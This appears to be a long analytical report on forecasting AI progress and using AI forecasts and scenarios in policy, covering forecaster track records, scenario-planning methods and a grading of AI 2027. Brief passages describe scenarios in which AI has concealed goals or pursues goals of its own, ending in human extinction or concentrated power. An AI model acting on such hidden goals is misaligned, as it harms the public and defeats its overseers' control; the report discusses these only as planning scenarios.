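Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* describes three tools that developers could build. "Ambient superforecasting" would let anyone type in a question about the future, as they would into a search engine, and get a probability as good as a superforecaster's. "Scenario planning on tap" would describe in detail what might follow from a decision and let users see how different assumptions change the results. The third would automatically analyze public sources so that ordinary people could see when a politician or company was acting in its own interest.

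These are proposals, although companies already sell something close to the first. A reader with experience of scenario planning objected to the second. This reader thought much of the value of scenario planning comes from bringing the relevant people together to think about the future. Officials who receive finished scenarios may lose the skill of doing this themselves, and may consider only the options the software lists. An institution could avoid some of this by having officials write their own scenarios first and then using AI to look for gaps.

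### When many institutions ask the same model

Suppose five ministries each have a 10% chance of overlooking the same danger. All five will overlook it one time in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they all rely on the same model and share its errors. Each ministry's forecasts are equally accurate in both cases, but ministries that share a model are unlikely to catch one another's mistakes.

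Using models from different companies only partly reduces the risk of shared errors, because the models are trained on much of the same text and search the same web. When researchers asked leading models to predict football results, their predictions matched one another far more often than they were correct, and taking a majority vote did not improve accuracy.

Market prices may not be an independent check either, because AI systems consult them and other AI systems trade in the same markets. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on the Kalshi exchange in seven months. An institution can look for shared errors by recording how often its systems miss in the same direction. It should also collect some human forecasts before anyone sees the AI's answer.

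### Forecasts that change the outcome

A widely trusted forecast can change the chance of the event it predicts. Suppose an attack on the hospitals has a 40% chance if nobody warns them, and for every ten points in the published forecast, they take precautions that cut the chance by six points. If the ministry publishes 40%, the chance falls to 16% and the forecast looks too high. If it publishes 25%, the chance falls to 25%, so the forecast is accurate, but the hospitals are less safe than if it had published 40%. The ministry can avoid this conflict between accuracy and safety by publishing the chance of an attack if hospitals take no further precautions.

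Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. If both developers in the stag hunt trust the same public forecast of whether the other will slow down, both will slow down when the forecast probability is high and race when it is low.

Alexander asked two AI systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, with technical checks on data centres. They put the chances at 1% and 2.2%. Funders who believed those figures might stop supporting work on a treaty, making one even less likely. Alexander did not give up on the idea, reasoning that nobody had tested the systems on questions like this one. That is fair, but people can say it of almost any forecast they dislike. Before seeing a system's answers, institutions should decide which kinds of question they will trust it on.

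Forecasts about AI itself need particular care. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year. A model may also know little about systems released since its training ended, and its maker has a stake in what it predicts about the maker's own products, safety and rivals. A regulator can check for favouritism by comparing a model's forecasts about its maker with those of competitors' models on the same questions, and scoring them all once the outcomes are known.

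### People and AI together

In an experiment with 991 people, access to an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, made people's forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate. This result doesn't show how much people add to an AI system that already forecasts as well as they do.

There is some reason to expect that averaging human and AI forecasts will improve accuracy. When two forecasts differ by *d*, the squared error of their average is lower than the average of their squared errors by *d*²/4. If a human panel and an AI system are equally accurate but typically 20 percentage points apart, averaging them improves the Brier score by 0.01. That is nearly as large as the elaborate system's lead over the best single model in the test by Liptay and colleagues. Averaging gains nothing if the panel repeats the AI's answer, so people should record their own forecasts before seeing the AI's.

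Some organisations already publish AI forecasts alongside human ones. For example, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents probabilities and reasoning from three AI systems alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community. Readers can see where the forecasts differ, which is often where more research would help most.

An institution can save its experts' time for cases where they might change a decision. For example, a health ministry may have concluded that it should buy protection if the chance of an attack exceeds 10%. If several AI systems with good records all put the chance at 1%, the ministry has little reason to convene a panel. If their forecasts range from 6% to 15%, people should check the evidence, especially on the motives and threats that AI systems have tended to misread. At a Harvard Kennedy School conference, Juliette Kayyem, a former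 American homeland security official, accepted using such tools up to the point of decision but wanted a person to remain responsible for what follows.

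## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

Researchers have tested panels, polls and markets mostly on elections, wars and company projects, which tend to change more slowly than AI. Some forecasts about AI are now old enough to check. Most underestimated what AI systems would be able to do, but forecasters made different mistakes about money, politics and public opinion.

### The tournament of 2022

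From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half subject experts, forecast dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they worked first alone, then in online groups of only superforecasters or only experts. Each group of superforecasters then joined a group of experts to debate and forecast again. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

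By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
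| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in green technology, but there the expectation made them less accurate. The median expert forecast a 2024 price of $3.50 a kilogram for hydrogen made with renewable electricity, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The experts' better results on AI may therefore be partly due to a general expectation of fast progress, as well as to knowledge of the field.

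Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly, which suited the formulas. A trend line would have helped less with the olympiad, because in 2022 AI systems had no record of medals to extrapolate.

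Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who is more accurate than five in six of the others. Even so, the median was no more accurate than trend extrapolation. An institution that pays for forecasts of AI progress should therefore extrapolate the trend first and ask forecasters to explain why their forecasts differ from it.

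The institute also wanted to know whether accuracy on near-term questions showed whose long-term forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The test used 38 questions, only some of them about AI, so it could have missed a modest correlation. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

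Superforecasters were also cautious about AI outside this tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' were still too low. Superforecasters usually start from base rates, which works well in geopolitics but may be a handicap when the past rate of change is a poor guide.

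### Forecasting 2025 a year ahead

Around the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. It recruited 421 participants, mainly through its newsletter and X. Epoch AI's analysis found that half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance of such machines leading to extremely bad outcomes. The participants were self-selected and had much higher expectations for AI progress than most AI experts.

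| Question about the end of 2025 | Level shown when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
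| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Will OpenAI raise its cybersecurity risk rating from low to medium? | low | 60% | yes |
| Will it raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high? | medium | 30% | yes |
| Will it raise its rating for model autonomy from low to medium? | low | 65% | yes |
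| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts were mostly close on the five tests, with the largest error on hacking. Some participants had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. That mistake would be a problem for a health ministry worried about attacks on its hospitals.

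The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, and these errors offset each other when the two groups were pooled.

The median forecast for revenue was only about half the true figure of $30.4 billion, partly because the survey's starting figure was too low. The survey started from $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. That is still well short of the true figure, as revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, which few people expected.

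The biological risk question shows how people can misjudge a danger by considering only one of two criteria. OpenAI would raise its rating to high if a model helped an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it gave meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many participants argued that models would not produce new kinds of threats. They seem to have been right about that, but the second condition was enough to raise the rating. The rating is also OpenAI's classification of its own models, so it measures the danger only indirectly.

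About a third of participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five tests, the ranges contained it 81% of the time on average, very close to the intended 80%. On revenue, they contained it only 58% of the time, so participants were overconfident in addition to underestimating revenue.

Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with people who expected them later. The two groups predicted scores on the five tests with similar accuracy, and the second group's slight advantage could easily be chance. A year of test scores therefore gave little evidence about which group was right about the longer term.

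### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy and colleagues describe, began in June 2025 and should run for at least three years. Its experts are prominent computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, the kinds of people governments are likely to consult. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The institute links participants' pay to their accuracy and weights the experts' answers to adjust for differences between those who took part and those who declined.

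Each monthly survey, or wave, has a theme. The first three covered general progress, science, and the adoption of AI in society, and later ones covered AI research, security, the economy and robotics. The median expert in the first three waves expected much slower progress than the heads of leading AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The experts also disagreed widely with each other, which accounted for about half the total variation in the forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

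Two early results suggest that the panel's medians are too low on tests of AI ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts collected in November and December 2025 for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. This is weak evidence about the panel's accuracy because, as one reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. The model solved five, and the forecast for 2026 implied about two.

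METR measures the longest software tasks, in a skilled person's working time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. When a survey of experts opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert also expected models to reach eight hours by 2030. If the length doubled every seven months, the slower of the two rates Anthropic gave for such tasks, models would reach eight hours in early 2027.

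Panelists in the same survey forecast the arrival of AGI, defined as a commercially available system that beats the top tenth of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

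Experts put the chance that AGI arrives by 2050 at 50% if it arrives this century. They also see a 20% chance that it does not, which makes the overall chance by 2050 about 40%. The overall chance rises to about 60% by 2065, so the panel's estimate reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065.

Panelists also raised their forecasts of how important AI will be by 2040. On a ten-point scale, experts' average forecast rose by 0.20 points in nine months and superforecasters' by 0.39. One such rise is unremarkable, but if a panel's forecasts keep rising survey after survey, its members are reacting too slowly to changes they could have foreseen.

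### A prize problem solved fourteen years early

LEAP surveyed its expert panel in August and September 2025 for *Wave 2* (2025). The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

AI needed only about a year. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the fluid-flow equations problem known as Navier–Stokes, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's Claude model. The volunteers who maintain the proof-checking language Lean certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

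If the experts' 10% chance of a solution by 2027 is spread evenly over the months, it implies about a 4% chance within a year. Even a calibrated panel would see a solution that early on one such question in 25, so the miss is less serious than it sounds.

The event is still some evidence about the panel. Suppose an official thinks the panel is equally likely to be calibrated, in which case 10% of its 10% forecasts come true, or too cautious, in which case 30% do. The event was three times as likely to happen if the panel is too cautious, so the official should now raise the probability of that from 50% to 75%. A second, independent event of this kind would raise it to 90%. The Riemann proof would add much less, because the same surge in AI's mathematical ability probably led to both solutions.

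Scoring the 60% forecast for 2040 as a success would also be a mistake because a question about whether something will happen by 2040 can be settled as yes at any time, but as no only after 2040. If the panel's 2040 forecasts were scored today, the sample would contain only events that had already happened, even those given a 5% chance. The panel would therefore seem far too cautious even if it was perfectly calibrated.

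*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measured this distortion on 2,018 Metaculus questions. Only 35 had been settled early and had scheduled dates still in the future, but including them visibly changed the forecasters' apparent calibration. The simplest remedy is to score each question only after its scheduled date, whatever the outcome. Under that rule, the panel's 2027 forecast will be the first of the three to be scored.

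Forecasters also disagreed about what the question meant. The prize's rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award, and many panelists with low forecasts said this made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible. Someone who read the question that way could have given a low probability while thinking AI might well find a proof in time, so the 10% reflects opinions about the prize rules as well as opinions about AI. Some panelists also counted any meaningful acceleration of mathematicians' work as substantial help, while others wanted a contribution that people probably could not have made alone.

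A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, so they were much less surprised than the median suggests. Panelists with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. They were right about the problem, although OpenAI published first. Panelists with low forecasts often relied on the base rate of one problem solved in 25 years.

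On Metaculus, 230 people answered isinlor's (2020) question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* They gave a 38% chance that it would be, without having to say when. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), required AI to work independently and a mathematics journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035.

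### Right about the trend, wrong about the date

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and its authors publicly grade the previous year's. They count 33 of their 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as correct (48%), 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Giving half credit for the partly correct predictions raises the score to 57%.

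These figures don't measure calibration, because the authors do not attach probabilities to their predictions. A score of 48% is not necessarily poor, since many of the predictions concern unusual events, and anyone could score better by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. The authors grade their own predictions, which matters most for the partial successes. In the latest round they recorded two successes, five partial successes and three misses.

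The scorecard helps show where predictions fail. With half credit included, predictions made up to 2024 scored 75% on companies' products and behaviour and 63% on research, but only 38% each on geopolitics and investment. Those last two groups contain only four predictions each, so one more success would have changed either score considerably.

Many of the wrong predictions were too early. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The prediction could have helped a ministry prepare for such controls, but a company that had staked its budget on the date would have lost money.

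### Tests, money, use and harm

Test scores are the easiest of these outcomes to forecast because they have a recent trend and a clear result. Experts and superforecasters have still repeatedly underestimated them. The AI Digest's participants were more accurate, perhaps because they followed the field closely and expected rapid progress. A general panel's median forecast is best treated as a cautious estimate of what AI will be able to do.

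Financial forecasts about AI have been both too low and too high. People underestimated the revenue of AI companies, while State of AI often predicted chip company mergers and acquisitions that never took place. A good sense of the market is little help in predicting a merger because one board or regulator can stop the deal, whereas total revenue depends on many customers.

Few forecasts about the use of AI have resolved, and even the present level of use can be uncertain. The median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel predicted that generative AI would assist 18% of work hours in the United States by 2030. Panelists saw a starting figure of 2%, but a later version of the study behind that figure implied about 4%, so the forecast means either ninefold growth or a little over fourfold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress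 Forecasts*, one panelist argues that AI's abilities are growing faster than people put them to use, because regulation slows adoption from city to city. Revenue growth in 2025 is some evidence against that view, though companies can pay for AI long before it changes how their staff work.

People have tended to underestimate the harm that models could help someone do and to overestimate how soon society would show the effects. The AI Digest's participants underestimated biological risk and overestimated public concern. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar split in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, AI agents and the cost of training runs, but the surge of AI propaganda and the ideologically divided internet he predicted did not arrive as described. Nardo sees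 the same pattern in the later scenario *AI 2027*.

Nardo concludes that forecasting AI will get harder because its course now depends more on politics, which has no trend line to extend. Two works with overlapping authors are weak evidence for a general rule, but the State of AI scorecard supports the same conclusion. Forecasters' records are weakest on the questions closest to an institution's decisions, such as whether a rival government will agree to a treaty.

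### Why many questions can amount to one test

Errors in forecasts about AI tend to occur together, so these results can't be treated as dozens of separate checks. OpenAI's o3 announcement raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25% and the best score on SWE-bench from 55% to about 72%, so anyone who had not expected such a model was too low on both. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five tests are closely related, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying ability.

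Suppose AI progress is fast in one year out of five, and that scores on five tests all pass some threshold in a fast year and all miss it otherwise. A calibrated panel gives each test a 20% chance of passing. All five forecasts then look wrong at once in every fast year, which is one year in five. An auditor who assumed the tests were independent would expect this only one year in 3,125, and would conclude that the panel was very poor at forecasting.

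The four AI results from the 2022 tournament can be read in the same two ways. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be the product of their probabilities, which is about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 using the experts'. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance would equal the smallest of the four probabilities, which is 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The chance implied by each group's forecasts is somewhere between its two figures. Even at 2.3%, the superforecasters look too cautious about AI, but the experts may just have been moderately unlucky.

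Statisticians have a rough formula for how many independent questions a set of related ones is worth:

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*],

where *n* is the number of questions and *ρ* (rho) is the average correlation between the errors on any two of them. If *ρ* is 0.5, five questions are worth 1.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth 2.0. More participants do not solve this problem either, since all 421 people in the AI Digest survey were forecasting the same year.

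Good overall results across many subjects can hide errors in particular ones. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million resolved prediction-market contracts in 12 fields and found their prices well calibrated overall. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, the study also found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. Forecasts that are too high in one field can cancel out forecasts that are too low in another, so an institution that cares about AI needs a separate record of how accurate AI forecasts have been.

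That record should cover several years, with forecasts about tests, money, use and harm scored separately. An institution should be slow to promote whoever did best in a single year. After a fast year, the top forecasters will include people who always predict fast progress, and the institution can't tell them apart from people with good judgement until it has seen how both do in a slow year.

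## Writing scenarios and playing them out

When nobody can reliably forecast how a rival government will behave, scenarios let planners prepare for several possibilities without first knowing which is right.

### Two uncertainties, four futures

The simplest method combines two uncertainties to make four futures. *Scenarios* (2024), a British government worksheet, describes how to do this in an afternoon. The group starts with at least ten factors that people at an earlier workshop judged both important and uncertain. Teams of four to eight people rewrite each factor as a line between two opposite outcomes and sort the lines into two categories, such as technological and social. They then vote for the most important and uncertain line in each category, and the facilitator draws the two winners as the axes of a square.

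Each quarter of the square represents a possible future. Teams spend 15 minutes on each one, noting how work, politics and daily life would differ from today and building on what the previous team wrote. They then name the futures, taking care not to give their preferred one the most flattering name. The workshop lasts three hours and twenty minutes. In an optional extra session, people imagine living in each future and recommend three changes that would make their policy work there.

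The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's lawmakers, based its scenarios for AI in 2035 on two axes, geopolitical tension and public acceptance of AI (*The future of AI in the world of work*, 2024). If both are high, defence needs drive AI development, while employers and workers agree on how to use it. If tension is high but acceptance is low, mistrust and restrictive rules leave Europe importing the little AI it uses. A programme to train office workers in AI might succeed in the first scenario but attract few participants in the second.

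The axes should be as independent as possible, or some of the four futures will make little sense. In the EESC's low-acceptance story, hostile states' use of AI turned Europeans against it, so the tension on one axis partly causes the mistrust on the other. The axes should also be things the planners can't control. OECD (2024) crossed safety with inclusion and got one ideal future, one terrible one and two in between. This helps people discuss what good governance involves, but a ministry learns little from finding that its plan works best in the ideal future.

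### From 32 futures to five

Two axes leave out a lot of what matters about AI. In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science used five: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. Taking the two extremes of each gives 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and dropped the combinations that seemed implausible or contradictory, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

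In June 2026 the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updated the set. It treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty, since people might use AI widely without losing their jobs to it, and scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. In "Slow Burn", AI improves slowly and defenders generally keep pace with attackers. In "Open Frontier", AI also improves slowly, but freely available models nearly match the leading companies' systems and attackers generally outpace defenders. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost all mental work and has concealed goals. The office left new British policies out of every scenario so that officials could add their own and see what changed. It did not estimate how likely each scenario is.

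Scenarios chosen by expert judgement can cover too narrow a range. On the office's scale, the lowest capability score for 2030 describes systems that support scientific discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs on their own. Less than three months after publication, OpenAI released the Navier–Stokes solution that its AI agents had found. Mathematics is easier to check than most science, so the description may still hold in other fields. But officials who took the five scenarios as the full range of possibilities would already have been surprised.

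### One story with dates and numbers

AI 2027, which the non-profit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a single course of events in detail. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates programming early in 2027 and uses its AI to speed up AI research. By the end of the year it has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. With a Chinese rival about two months behind, OpenBrain's leaders have to decide whether to keep using a system that may have goals of its own. In one ending they race on and humanity dies out. In the other they slow down, but a few people end up with enormous power.

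Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo explains the method in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. He also wrote the 2021 scenario that Nardo examined. The team started at the end of 2024 and wrote one period at a time, extending trends and asking how companies and governments would react. When they reached the strangest parts of 2027, they paused to play war games and took ideas from them. More than 100 people commented on a draft, including congressional staff and think-tank researchers. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable. The project took five people more than half a year.

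Writing events in order forces authors to ask what each would cause. In one war game, players had very capable AI systems build a reliable lie detector. American and Chinese leaders could then question each other's officials about cheating, which made a treaty credible. The president also used the device to test his own officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a counter-coup. Kokotajlo said the team hadn't thought about any of this before the game.

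### Working back from a wanted outcome

An institution that knows what future it wants can start there and plan backwards. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024) calls this backcasting. Planners describe the outcome, ask what would have to be in place shortly before it, and repeat the question until they reach something they could start now. Suppose two governments want to be able to check by 2030 that neither is training a forbidden model. Inspectors would need working equipment in data centres by 2029, so engineers would need an agreed design by 2028, and somebody would have to fund the research in 2027.

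*AI 2040* (also known as Plan A), published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes what the group thinks should happen rather than what it expects. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Even with the delay, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

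The writers had to revise earlier parts of the story to make a later event plausible. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains that they wanted the two countries to agree on a pause before AI could outdo the best programmers, but then realised that a robust deal would need verification technology, much of which did not exist. So they added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop it. This realisation also changed their priorities for real policy.

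They recommend asking at each step what happens next and whether anyone involved could do better for themselves by acting differently. A treaty that a government would gain from breaking fails this test unless something in the scenario stops the government from breaking it. One reader objected that leaders often act on ego or whim, and gave American tariffs as an example. A reader of Plan A pointed out that it never considers a US government takeover of the AI companies, though the government has the legal powers to do this and might win votes by it.

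Authors looking for a path to a good outcome can easily overlook such turns. The AI Futures Project compares a successful scenario to a builder's blueprint. A client should ask for the blueprint before awarding a contract, but the blueprint alone is no reason to award it.

### Why detail persuades

Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8^10, or 11%. Adding an eleventh step at 80% lowers it to 9%, though the extra step may well make the story more convincing.

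In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment with 115 professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations, both in that year. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone. But the second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, presumably because the invasion gave them a reason to expect the suspension.

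Kokotajlo accepts that each added claim makes a story less likely. He says AI 2027 is extremely unlikely to come true exactly as written, but he expects reality to resemble it broadly. The same reasoning about added claims applies to any equally detailed story, including one in which AI changes very little.

A story made of the most likely steps can also get the date wrong. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have a 30% chance of delaying AI. The author leaves out all three because each probably won't happen. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one delays AI is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* uses these figures to explain why the authors' median dates were later than the dates in the story. Max Harms makes a similar point in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, calling the scenario "unrealistically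 smooth" and predicting that people would look back on it as too fast.

### Testing a plan against a story

An unlikely scenario can still be useful for testing a plan, because whatever makes the plan fail there may make it fail in many others. The health ministry could test its plans against Slow Burn, where the chance of an attack on its hospitals is 3%, and Open Frontier, where it is 25%. Suppose, as before, that an attack would cost 100 million and that full protection costs 10 million and prevents the whole loss. As a third option, the ministry could spend 3 million on preparations now and another 9 million on full protection once it is clear that the world is heading for Open Frontier.

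| Plan | Expected cost in Slow Burn (millions) | Expected cost in Open Frontier (millions) | Largest regret (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3 | 25 | 15 |
| Full protection now | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Prepare, then decide | 6 | 12 | 3 |

Regret is the difference between a plan's cost and the cost of the best plan for that scenario. Preparing is never the cheapest plan, but its regret is always small, and the ministry can see this without knowing which scenario is more likely. The figures assume that the ministry recognises Open Frontier before an attack comes.

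Forecasts can narrow the choice. If *p* is the chance of Open Frontier, the expected costs of the three plans are 3 + 22*p*, 10 and 6 + 6*p*. Preparing is cheapest on average when *p* is between about 19% and 67%, so the ministry's forecasters only need to judge whether *p* falls in that range.

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with forecasting. Planners write several scenarios, identify what the early signs of each would be, and turn those signs into clusters of questions that forecasters can answer. As the forecasts change and the questions resolve, planners can see which scenario the world is moving towards.

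A sign is informative only if it is more likely in one scenario than in another. Suppose the ministry gives Open Frontier a 20% chance. It asks whether anyone will release a freely downloadable model by June that can break into a well-defended test network. Officials put the chance of this at 60% if the world is heading for Open Frontier and 20% if it is heading for Slow Burn. If someone releases such a model, the chance of Open Frontier rises to 43%. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 69%, and the ministry should then buy full protection immediately. If June passes without a release, the chance falls to 11% and the ministry can save its money.

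This calculation treats the two scenarios as the only possibilities. In practice the ministry should reserve some probability for futures that nobody has described, and write a new scenario if events stop fitting the existing ones.

### How AI 2027 has held up

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first months of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. For each numerical prediction, it estimates how fast the world moved relative to the scenario, with 100% meaning the same pace. For example, the scenario had the leading company reach a value of $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI was worth that much in October. Counting from the scenario's publication in April, this took about six months instead of two, or about a third of the predicted pace.

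The average over all 15 predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. Seven of the predictions were about computing power, which the authors considered less informative about progress than what AI could do, so they averaged within categories first and then across them. This gave between 58% and 66%, depending on whether they used means or medians, and they settled on roughly 65%. Their reason for grouping the predictions is sensible, but grouping them lowered the result by about ten points or more.

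In the story, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Some individual predictions were close. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against $18 billion in the story. Others were well off, including the prediction that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached only 74.5%. In the story, the leading company was also three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but its authors later judged the real lead to be two months at most.

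By August 2026 the authors put the pace at between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method, and Kokotajlo used 75%. The authors had meanwhile removed predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 test scores. Because the earlier and later figures cover different sets of predictions, the change doesn't necessarily mean that AI had started to catch up with the story.

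Their largest error in August was about public concern. They had expected 4% of Americans to name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027, but the poll showed no movement toward that figure. The chapter on mid-2026 also described China's government merging its AI projects and giving them priority for computing power, which had not happened as far as the authors could tell.

The story's central claim is that AI will soon speed up its own development enormously, and these grades mostly cover the period before that is supposed to happen. A steady 75% pace through 2026 would be consistent with that claim, but also with much more gradual progress afterwards.

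### Forecasts that moved both ways

The authors' timelines lengthened during 2025. When AI 2027 came out, one of them, Eli Lifland, had a median date of 2030 for AI that outperforms the best programmers. In early 2026, Lifland's median for full automation of coding was in the early 2030s, and Kokotajlo's was 2029. By August, the team had moved its dates slightly earlier.

One calculation behind the August forecasts depends heavily on a few estimates. Kokotajlo thought that AI was making programmers at leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 times their unaided speed, and that this gain was doubling every five months. Full automation would correspond to working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they would take about 21 months, until spring 2028.

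The starting figure is hard to measure. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a speed-up of about four times, but people may overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo treated METR's lowest estimate, 1.04 times, as roughly the minimum. From that starting point, the gain would have to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes almost nine doublings and moves the date to spring 2030. The full model gave a 70% chance of automation by January 2030, which Brendan Halstead, another member of the team, lowered to 60% to allow for things the model leaves out.

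These forecasts are also conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically possible, so if a government slowed development, that wouldn't prove them wrong.

### What critics said

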